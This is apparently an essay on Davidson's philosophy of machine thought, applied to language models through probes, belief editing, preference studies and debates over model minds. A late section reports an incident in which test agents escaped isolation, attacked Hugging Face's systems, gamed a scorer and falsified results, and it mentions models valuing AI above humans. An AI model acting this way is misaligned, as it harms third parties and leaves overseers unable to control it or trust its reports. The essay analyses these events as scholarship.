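Davidson thought that a machine could have beliefs. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), he reasons that people are physical objects that work according to physical laws, so nothing in principle stops someone from building an object just like a person. He writes in "What Thought Requires" (2001) that the philosophical problem is to know what would show that the builder had succeeded.

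Successfully predicting what a machine will do would not show that it thinks. In "Rational Animals", Davidson describes an observer who can explain a heat-seeking missile's movements only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. The observer may be justified, but he is wrong. The missile moves that way because its designers had such a desire and such beliefs, and it has nothing like the range of behaviour a thinker needs. Dennett could agree that the pattern in the missile's behaviour is very limited, so the harder case is a machine that behaves in as many ways as we do.

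### An artificial man

"The Material Mind" (1973) is about a machine of this kind. In it, scientists who know everything about the physical workings of the brain build a man, whom Davidson calls Art, out of a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically indistinguishable from a man, inside and out, and nobody could tell by watching, prodding or talking to him that he came from a laboratory. When a pin pricks him, he jumps back, looks surprised and says "Ouch!", and his makers can explain in purely physical terms why he moved as he did.

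The makers have not reduced psychology to physics by building Art. They used no law that connects a belief or a pain with a physical state, and Davidson holds that there are no strict laws of that kind. To show what the makers' knowledge leaves out, he asks how they would discover what Art means by a word.

Suppose Art's makers know exactly which patterns of light and sound would make him say "That's a whale" when someone asks him what a thing is. They also need to know what he would say if he learned that the thing was not a mammal, and knowing that will not help unless they know what he means by "mammal". If a whale looks tiny to him, he may still call it a whale because he believes he is looking through the wrong end of a telescope. His use of the word depends on so many other words and beliefs that the makers cannot match its meaning with one fixed part of his brain.

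Searching Art's brain for intentions would be no easier, since intentions are as hard to interpret as words. Even if the makers had used the kind of circuits that process information in a computer, that would not settle the matter. The data in a computer is information for the people who use it, but the makers want to know whether what Art's circuits store is information for Art. They have to interpret him charitably, as they would anyone else.

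The makers have all the evidence they could want, because they could calculate what Art would say in any situation and interpret these predicted conversations without waiting for real ones. But they cannot use physics to judge which interpretation makes the best sense of him. Lewis would reply that they could also calculate which of Art's states have the causal role of which belief. The whale example does not refute Lewis, because he too defines attitudes together. The disagreement is again about whether a causal role can include standards of rationality.

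Davidson concedes that each psychological event in Art would be a physical event and that, apart from Art's origin, we would have as much reason to consider him a voluntary agent as anyone else. We would change our minds if we found a radio receiver inside him and learned that another person was using it to move him. Davidson's argument would apply equally to an ordinary man whose physical workings we knew completely.

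### What typed answers can show

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which the judge knows far less than Art's makers do. As Davidson describes it in "Turing's Test" (1990), an interrogator types questions at two terminals. A hidden woman answers at one and a hidden computer at the other. The woman tries to help the interrogator tell which is which, while the computer is programmed to deceive him. The computer's score is the percentage of trials in which he takes it for the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes.

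Davidson notes that even a pebble connected to a terminal would get a score, perhaps a respectable one, because the interrogator might take it for "an especially truculent woman". A machine might also think but be easy to tell from a person. He therefore drops the comparison with a person and has the interrogator judge only whether a single object thinks. He approves of hiding what the object is made of. He would still believe his best friend could think if the friend turned out to have hatched from an egg or to be made of silicon.

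If the machine gives sensible answers in good English, Davidson accepts that thought must be responsible for them, but the thought may have been the programmer's. A programmer who knew what "dog" refers to could have given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then mean something, as the words in a printed timetable do, without the machine meaning anything by them.

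We can usually find out what people mean in two ways. Because we know that they are people, we can assume that they learned their words in the usual way, among the things the words are about. We can also watch how they respond to things that we see too. The test excludes both, so we can learn less from a machine's answers than from a stranger's letters. Davidson objects that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that the interrogator cannot look inside the machine.

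This needs a small qualification, because the messages are outside the machine. The interrogator can ask how many words his last question contained and check the answer against his screen. That gives him some evidence about what the machine means by "word" and "question", but not about what it means by "dog".

Davidson would bring the object into the open, so that the interrogator can see how its answers depend on events that both of them can observe. It would therefore need a body and some way of perceiving things. Its sense organs need not resemble ours, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people. But if its size, its movements or what it could perceive differed too much from ours, this would limit communication and, Davidson thinks, thought.

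Watching a machine respond correctly to the things around it does not settle whether it means what it says. A machine with a camera may say "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range simply because somebody installed the right program. Davidson compares this with a case from Hilary Putnam, in which a man learned the word "dog" from "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. The man is disposed to say just what we would say, but his word applies to cogs, so he is mistaken when he calls a dog a "dog". What someone means therefore depends on the past as well as on present dispositions. We can usually infer enough about a person's past from a brief meeting, but the interrogator has to be told about a machine's past or watch the machine for long enough.

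Turing had considered building a machine with the mind of a child and letting it learn, but only as an efficient way to produce an adult mind. Davidson thinks a machine that had learned nothing from the world could not think, but he agrees with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can understand the thing being tested.

### Why the program would not explain the thinking

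In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson argues that even if engineers built a machine that thinks, its complete program would explain why it produces certain marks or sounds, but not what it thinks. A program specifies which marks lead to which others, but not what any of them represent. Someone who knew only the program therefore could not tell what the machine meant, or whether it meant anything, but it does not follow that the machine could not mean anything.

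Davidson illustrates this with a man who counts sheep to fall asleep. A few goats are mixed in with the sheep, and he is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can still number the animals. The sheep are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, and the goats are 3, 9, 10 and 11. He can pick out every animal by its number, but he cannot use the numbers to state that goats have horns or to classify the thirteenth animal. Similarly, we might be able to describe every event in the machine in the language of its program and still have no general way to pick out the beliefs.

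An engineer could reply that we should describe more than the program. If we also described the machine's camera and the things in front of it, we could mention dogs without using psychological words. Davidson's point about marks does not count against this wider description, so he needs another argument.

Davidson compares beliefs with solubility. We can explain why salt dissolved by saying that it is soluble, but chemists can replace this explanation with an account of what salt is made of. Beliefs are also dispositions, but Davidson argues that engineers cannot replace explanations that cite them in the same way, because we identify beliefs partly by what it is reasonable to believe along with them. Chemists do not need to consider what is reasonable to identify what is soluble. This is his argument from "Mental Events", and it is no stronger for machines than it was for people.

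### Reacting without judging

Davidson thought that the machines of his day had no beliefs, partly because they knew and wanted too little. He held that playing chess requires wanting to win, which takes a general idea of winning, of rules and of games. It also requires other desires that can compete with the desire to win. A computer may tell travellers that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8.30 a.m., but it does not know this, because it does not know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Programmers could in principle add such facts to its memory. Until they had added much of the basic information that people have, Davidson would say that the system represented the flight times but had no beliefs about them.

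More information would not be enough if the machine merely reacted to things. In "Externalisms", Davidson discusses a solitary animal that can cope with endless contingencies and learn to cope with more. He remarks that familiar machines already let us imagine such abilities without thought. We can say that the animal or machine discriminates shapes and colours, but this does not mean it has concepts of them. Davidson writes that the animal "is reacting appropriately; it is not judging".

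"What Thought Requires" gives the more detailed example of a fly, which has two small organs behind its wings that work as gyroscopes and crashes without them. Davidson denies that a mechanical fly would be giving any thought to the forces on its wings, though its builder might be inclined to say that it calculated them. He makes a related point about an octopus that has been trained to choose a W but chooses a V. It has gone wrong by its trainer's standard, but to have a concept of the letter it would have to be able to recognize the error itself.

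A robot might say "dog" when it sees an animal in the distance and "cat" when it gets closer. It may have corrected a mistake, or it may only have reacted to two different views. Davidson holds that thought requires a grasp of the possibility of error, but that nobody can state the difference between these two cases in non-psychological terms. He therefore cannot give engineers a specification for a machine that has this grasp. They would have to build the robot first and then find out whether it made sense to interpret it as a thinker.

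### The conditions and what they leave out

Taken together, the essays require any thinker to:

1. have a past that includes causal dealings with the sorts of things it thinks about;
2. interact with objects that others can observe, and communicate with other speakers about them;
3. have many connected beliefs and desires;
4. understand that what it thinks may be false.

None of these conditions concerns what a thinker is made of. Davidson writes that we could just as well be made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice, if these could do what our materials do. He allows that perhaps only organic materials can work fast enough in something the size of a brain, but he regards this as a technical question of no philosophical interest. Being built rather than born is no obstacle either, since a machine can acquire a past after it leaves the factory.

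### A duplicate with no past

Suppose that Art came into existence this morning and happens to be an exact physical duplicate of Bruno. He behaves just as Bruno would. He calls dogs "dogs" and talks to the neighbours about them, and when he finds no coin in his pocket, he says he was wrong to think there was one. As far as anyone can tell from his behaviour, he meets the last three conditions. He is excluded only by the first, and failing it makes no difference to what he does. On Davidson's view, Art has no thoughts yet, for the same reason as Swampman.

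Davidson's examples do not fully support this verdict. He points out that nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it. Art likewise cannot remember Bruno's schooldays, because remembering something requires some causal contact with it. But people can *believe* that something happened to them when it did not, so Art might believe that he went to school. The example of the man who learned "dog" from cogs shows that different pasts can give a word different meanings, but since he too has a past, it does not show that someone without one means nothing.

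The verdict also fits badly with Davidson's view that the only test for thought is a human interpreter's ability to understand. A visitor who knew nothing of Art's origin would understand him at once. Davidson can say that she is justified but mistaken, like the observer of the missile, because she wrongly assumes Art has an ordinary past. But that observer could discover his mistake by noticing how little else the missile does, whereas nothing Art did would reveal the visitor's mistake to her.

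Like Swampman, Art would need only time to acquire a suitable past, so at some point he would begin to have thoughts, although he would still behave exactly as Bruno would. In "Turing's Test", Davidson treats thoughtfulness as a matter of degree. This makes the change less abrupt, but we still need a reason to think that what Art gains is thought rather than just a past.

Copying a machine raises the further question of whose past counts. Suppose a robot spends ten years learning about dogs among people, and engineers then copy its memory into a new robot. "Representation and Interpretation" requires that a thought about dogs "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples". The new robot meets this requirement, because its states come from the first robot's dealings with dogs. But the essay also requires a thinker to have learned a great deal from the world, and the new robot has not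 yet learned anything. It seems more reasonable to require only the causal link with dogs, since the new robot's resemblance to the old one is no coincidence, unlike Swampman's resemblance to Davidson. But we would then have to explain why the first robot's past counts for the copy when a programmer's knowledge of dogs does not count for the machine they program.

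## Attributing belief and intention to language models

The machines Davidson discussed mostly followed rules that a programmer had written, but nobody writes the rules of a *language model*. Instead, engineers train a large network of numerical units to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. An automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, its *weights*, to improve the predictions. Further training strengthens whatever produces answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The finished model can hold a conversation, and many models first write a *chain of thought*, a text that leads up to the answer. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so that it can run programs or search the web.

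Some people credit language models with linguistic and cognitive capacities like ours, while others see only shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which affect what counts as evidence. Suppose a model answers "Oslo" whenever someone asks for the capital of Norway. Lewis would ask whether one of its internal states has the causal role of believing that Oslo is the capital. Millikan would ask whether training preserved that state because it matched the facts, as natural selection preserved the beaver's splash. Dennett would be satisfied if attributing this belief to the model, along with others, reliably predicted what it did, such as which flight it booked for someone visiting the Norwegian parliament. Davidson would also ask about the model's history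 and its interactions with other speakers and the things around them.

### Interpreting a model from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers explain a model's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, an approach he calls *propositional interpretability*. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, such as whether it represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as a goal.

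The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement (with a probability of 0.8) that a queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Nobody could write a complete log, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests listing only the attitudes that are active or important.

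Chalmers presents the project as a descendant of radical interpretation. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, Lewis imagined working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use what is inside Karl's head. In a third version, for artificial intelligence, the interpreter starts from a system's weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history. Engineers can know nearly everything about the computation in a model, although nobody will know everything physical about Karl.

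The contrast between Davidson and Lewis is fair as a description of the evidence each allows, but Davidson had considered interpreters who know all about a system's insides, such as the makers of Art, his artificial man. Davidson and Lewis disagree about whether an inner state could show that the best interpretation of someone's behaviour was wrong. Suppose a model always behaves as if Oslo were the capital of Norway, but engineers find inside it a state they had previously identified as the belief that Bergen is. Davidson would say they had misidentified the state. Lewis could agree if the state no longer had the causal role of that belief, so even for him, which belief a state counts as depends on what the state does.

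Chalmers also considers the objection that content depends on surroundings. If a model's word "water" is about water only because of a causal connection with water, an interpreter can't determine its content from the computation alone. He suggests either including the surroundings among the facts the interpreter starts from, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks would be enough for most purposes.

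### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small program that tries to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. To build one that distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher would:

1. collect statements whose truth is already known;
2. run the model on each statement and record the activity of some of its units as a list of numbers, a;
3. find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores;
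4. test the probe on statements that played no part in step 3.

In a common version, the score is:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here w · a is the sum of each number in a multiplied by its weight in w, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −0.5, then w · a + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the score is about 0.88. The probe therefore classifies the statement as true.

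Success in step 4 shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers mentions the standard complaint that correlations are easy to find. The best response is to change the activity and see whether the model's output changes. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activity which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the activity so that a probe read a black piece on a square as white, the network's moves became more appropriate to a board with a white piece there.

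This experiment provides better evidence than a correlation. In Dretske's terms, the state carries information about the board, and the experiment shows that it also has some of the effects Lewis would expect of a belief about the board. The altered network even makes something like a mistake, since it plays as though a black piece were white. But Othello has a small board and fixed rules, so the researchers always knew the correct interpretation. Chalmers points out that this is much harder to know in realistic cases.

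The frog's problem returns with statements about the world. If people widely accept nearly all the true statements in step 1, a probe could succeed by detecting acceptance rather than truth. Testing it on popular misconceptions would distinguish truth from wide acceptance, but not from, say, acceptance by encyclopedia writers. Representing a statement as true is also different from believing it. A model writing a villain's lines may need to keep track of which of them are false.

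Most probes also detect one proposition at a time, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this by using one probe for names, another for countries, and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy from a model's activity, although nobody trained a probe for that proposition. Chalmers finds the method suggestive but far from a thought log, and he sees no obvious way to extend probes from belief to goals.

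### Whether an edited belief behaves like a belief

Davidson would ask how a state that researchers identify as a belief is connected with the model's other states. An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), which Chalmers also describes, is relevant here. They located activity in the language model GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then changed the model so that it produced "Rome" instead. Related answers changed too, and the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

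This looks like a change of belief with some of its natural consequences. But when later researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply "the Eiffel Tower". The method also seemed sensitive to words rather than concepts, since it handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would not have these problems, so the edit probably changed a habit of continuing certain sentences rather than a belief. GPT-J is an old model by 2026 standards, and the failure may be due more to the editing method than to models in general. The experiment is still a good example of how to test for holism, because it checks whether a change to one supposed belief reaches the others it should affect.

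Researchers can also search a model's activity for features without choosing them in advance. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained a second network to describe the model's activity using 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at any time. One unit responded to texts and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just under half of the units seemed to have an intelligible meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them. Another unit was active when the model was flattering someone. As Chalmers points out, a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, so this unit may correspond to a trait of the model rather than to something it represents.

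### Whether a model's choices fit a scale

Ramsey and the Stanford experimenters measured people's desires by checking whether their choices fitted a consistent scale. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They collected a model's choices between pairs of outcomes and looked for a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that matches the choices.

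*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies this approach to preferences about education, explains that they used a Thurstonian model, named after the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It allows for the fact that someone may choose differently when facing the same options again. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

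P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that x has an average utility of 2, y of 1 and z of 0, and each has a variance of ½. The formula predicts that the model will choose x over y about 84 per cent of the time, y over z about 84 per cent of the time, and x over z about 98 per cent of the time. If the model usually chose x over y and y over z but also z over x, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities would fit them well.

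Mazeika and colleagues report that independently sampled preferences from current models were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in models "in a meaningful sense". Some of these values were unintended, such as valuing AI systems above human beings.

The result shows that a model's answers to such questions are not just noise, but it does not distinguish a model that wants things from one that predicts what someone with certain wants would say. Models learn from texts by people whose preferences are fairly coherent, and a larger model predicts such texts better, so coherence would increase with size in either case. *How AI Systems Think About Education* presents the finding as a challenge to the assumption that models only reflect biases in their training data. The finding does challenge that assumption if the biases are supposed to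 be unconnected, but training data could also give a model a coherent set of biases.

A good fit also doesn't show that the scale is stable. Anyone who has to choose between two outcomes will pick one, even if they don't care which they get. A model's answers might fit one coherent scale when every question has the same form, and another when the wording, the language or the order of the options changes. Chalmers observes that models' verdicts on many issues depend on the prompt, which suggests to him that they make different judgements at different times. A scale that shifted in this way would describe how a model answers one questionnaire, not what it wants. A convincing test would need repeat sessions like those at Stanford, with the questions asked in different ways.

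The Stanford students gambled with their own pay, while a model that chooses between two descriptions usually gets neither outcome. Its choices in tasks where it can act would be better evidence of what it wants. The experimenter must also assume that the model understands the descriptions, an assumption Davidson's unified theory tried to avoid.

### Philosophers who accept or reject the attribution

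*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls any view that attributes mental states to language models *inflationism*. Most inflationists argue for particular mental states, but in *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that sophisticated models have almost the whole range, including understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They take no position on consciousness. They start from ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that answering a question takes knowledge, that knowing something involves believing it, and that acting involves intending. They think it is a mistake to start from the details of the computation and object that a model is "just" a predictor of words.

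The complaint about "just" is fair, because a description of neurons would make people sound equally mindless. But the argument still depends on its first step, which is to take the everyday description of the model literally. Davidson would agree that anyone who answers a question has beliefs, so he would deny that the computer with Alitalia's timetable answers questions in this sense. Cappelen and Dever therefore need grounds for the first step that don't presuppose that the model has a mind.

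Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They ask separately whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. On the first question, they argue that models do well by the standards of informational, causal, structural and biological theories, and they reject several sceptical objections. They leave the second question open. This division is useful because there can be evidence of one without the other, as with a model that represents an Othello board but has no lasting goals. It is less useful to a holist, who thinks that nothing counts as a belief until it combines with desires to produce action.

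On the other side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that:

1. words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has intentions of the right kind;
2. language models cannot plausibly have such intentions;
3. so the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

They reject the replies that a model can defer to the people whose words it uses and that meaning consists only in relations among concepts. They also explain why the outputs seem meaningful, and allow that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. A Davidsonian could accept the first premise but would not expect to settle the second before interpreting the model, since an interpreter has to work out what a speaker intends and means at the same time. The argument therefore gives an inflationist little reason to change their view, since someone who thinks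 that models intend to answer questions will reject the second premise.

### Whether human text passes on triangulation

Even if people give words their meaning, a model might inherit it. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) hold that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, so a system that captures those patterns can produce human-like text without mental capacities. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses Steffen Koch's proposal that a name in a model's output refers to whatever the writers of the training texts used it to refer to, because a chain of communication connects the model's use of the name to theirs. The article rejects such chains but argues that the intentions behind the model's design can still give its outputs meaning and allow them to be true or false.

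Both proposals could be correct even if the model means nothing by its words, as Davidson's example of a printed timetable shows. A copied map can show accurately where a river is even if the copier never saw it, because surveyors once took sightings of it. Human text may pass on the results of triangulation in the same way. People have looked at bushes together and argued about them, and their sentences preserve what they agreed on. But Verheggen requires a speaker to have taken part in such exchanges, not just to have read about them. People learn many words from other words, as Anna may have learned about Lisbon from books, but she already knew words that she had learned among the things they apply to.

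Conversation gives a model some of what is missing, because the user and the model can respond to the same object. If a user asks for a twelve-line poem and gets eleven lines, the user's complaint and the model's correction are both responses to that poem. The user and the model can even settle a disagreement about the number of lines by counting them. But the object they share is a text, and the model cannot look outside to check a user's claim that it is raining.

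Many models also accept photographs, so a user and a model can respond to the same picture of an animal, and one can point out that it has a fox's tail. The picture is a common cause of both responses, as the gazelle was for the two lionesses, and so is the fox. The distance problem therefore remains, although it is no worse than for people who discuss an animal they have seen only in photographs. The user, unlike the model, has encountered live animals, but the model's connection with the people who photographed and described them may be enough to make up for this.

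Tools strengthen the case for attributing beliefs to a language model, because an agent's actions have consequences. An agent may write that a program will run, then start it and get an error message. Like the solitary woman who looks for a rock beside her blackberry bush, the agent doesn't control what it finds. It also deals directly with files, programs and error messages, and can discuss them with people and other agents that deal with the same ones. On Davidson's principles, the case that an agent means *file* by "file" is therefore better than the case that it means *dog* by "dog".

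It is harder to say whether anything in the agent learns from these exchanges. Davidson required a thinker to have learned a great deal from the world. When a user corrects a model, the correction usually affects only the rest of that conversation, because the model's weights stay the same. Engineers can train later versions on such exchanges, but then we have to decide whether one version's past counts as part of the next version's past, as we did for the robot with a copied memory.

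### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent was told to break into a test program by using one particular weakness, and to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's makers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into in that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

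The agents' motive was soon disputed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that, in an early account by OpenAI, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the automatic system that marked the agents' work.

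The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, with their chains of thought. For the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, they had other AI agents list the reasons that each expressed. An agent could express several:

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
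| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or access | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI agents also judged that the main motive for around 60 of the 100 was to learn about the scorer, and that for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or earlier records. In his summary, published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also calls learning how the scorer worked the most common reason.

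These figures are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The model that made them often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. The same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. More than 7 per cent of the records contained results that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests.

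The agents' actions provide independent evidence. Within hours of starting to communicate, they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. OpenAI had set up the test so that submitting this flag was enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag in case having seen it counted against them. These efforts make little sense unless we attribute to the agents a desire to pass and a false belief about the scorer. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks had no solutions, which fits better with an interest in the scorer than with a search for solutions.

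#### A functionalist's assessment

A functionalist would ask whether a state with the causal role of an intention produced the attack. The chains of thought may have helped cause what the agents did, and not just reported it, because a model's later outputs depend on the text it has already written. But Chalmers warns that chains of thought often misrepresent and probably omit much of what leads to an answer. He cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models often gave false reasons for their answers.

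Some of the agents' behaviour also fits Bratman's description of intentions as commitments that help people coordinate. One agent had promised to carry out an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing. It later tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its word, and its chain of thought then gave "continuity and fairness" as reasons to go ahead. (METR was not certain that it did.)

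Davidson's question about the man who poisons Charles arises here too. Almost all of the 100 agents expressed interest in the scorer and most also expressed interest in solutions, so we cannot tell from the records alone which reason they acted on. An experiment might help to settle this. If agents that already knew how the scorer worked lost interest in Hugging Face, while agents that already had the solutions did not, that would support METR's conclusion. The investigators could not run any such experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. For a functionalist, METR's claim is therefore a plausible causal hypothesis that still needs to be tested by the kind of intervention the Othello researchers carried out.

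#### An interpretationist's assessment

Dennett would accept without such an experiment that the agents had beliefs and desires, provided that attributing these predicted what they did. Attributing the false belief about the scorer predicts their behavior well. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted to pass and already had the flag would expect them to submit it. Adding the false belief explains why they spent days on otherwise pointless work.

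The motive for the attack is less definite. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how entering Hugging Face's systems would help them, and joined in hoping to find something interesting. Saying that these agents "intended to learn how the scorer worked" may attribute a more precise intention than any pattern in their behaviour supports. An interpretationist could say there is no further fact about which motive was real.

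We also have to decide what has the intention. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one model, but they did not all do the same thing, and at least one decided to stay out of the attack because the attack was malicious. So it makes more sense to attribute the intention to each agent than to the model. Chalmers takes a similar view of conversations in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

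#### A Davidsonian's assessment

Davidson denied that a heat-seeking missile wants anything, partly because its designers' desires explain what it does. That kind of explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's agents. The engineers presumably wanted agents that were good at passing tests, but they did not want the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the instructions ruled out every method except the intended one. The agents' behavior was also far more varied than a missile's.

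The agents even settled disagreements about things that several of them could observe. Parts of the computer system they were running on sometimes restarted without explanation. An early suggestion was that the system was running out of memory, but it lost support when other agents reported restarts while little memory was in use. Another time, an agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others pointed out that the prediction was wrong. These exchanges resemble those that Verheggen thinks necessary for the concept of objectivity, since the agents discussed a shared object and none of them could simply decide the outcome.

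A Davidsonian could still hesitate, because the agents had learned from human texts how people argue about evidence, and their messages might have followed the usual course of such arguments without any grasp of error. This is the dilemma about awareness again, and Davidson can only recommend more interpretation. The investigators were well placed to do this because, unlike Turing's interrogator, they could compare the agents' words with events in the same computer system. If the agents' messages and actions still made sense under this scrutiny, the remaining reason to deny them beliefs about the scorer would be that they lacked a suitable past, though they had at least dealt with the computer system for several days.

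### Predicting behaviour and attributing a mind

An engineer who says that the agents believed the scorer would check their methods may mean only that they behaved as though they believed it. That claim can be true and useful whatever we conclude about their minds. It would be false if, for instance, the agents behaved the same way after learning that there was no such check. METR's evidence supports this predictive claim without depending on any theory of belief.

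Chalmers introduced the terms *quasi-belief* and *quasi-desire* for this use. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing that p. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that interpretationists define belief in the same way, whereas Chalmers is only defining a new word. Someone can therefore say that the agents had quasi-beliefs about the scorer without deciding whether these were beliefs. Dennett would see no difference between quasi-beliefs and beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that the agents had quasi-beliefs and still deny that they meant anything.

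In his work on interpretability, Chalmers proposes a similarly undemanding notion of a goal or representation, which even a thermostat satisfies. He considers this a practical way for researchers to avoid arguments about minds. It works as long as they only want to predict what a system will do. But they cannot infer from a successful prediction that the system has a mind, since by this standard a thermostat would have one too.

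The new terms do not provide a reduction either, because the definition of quasi-belief, like Dennett's account of belief, depends on the ordinary concept. The definition also leaves open what else, if anything, a system with quasi-beliefs would need in order to have beliefs.
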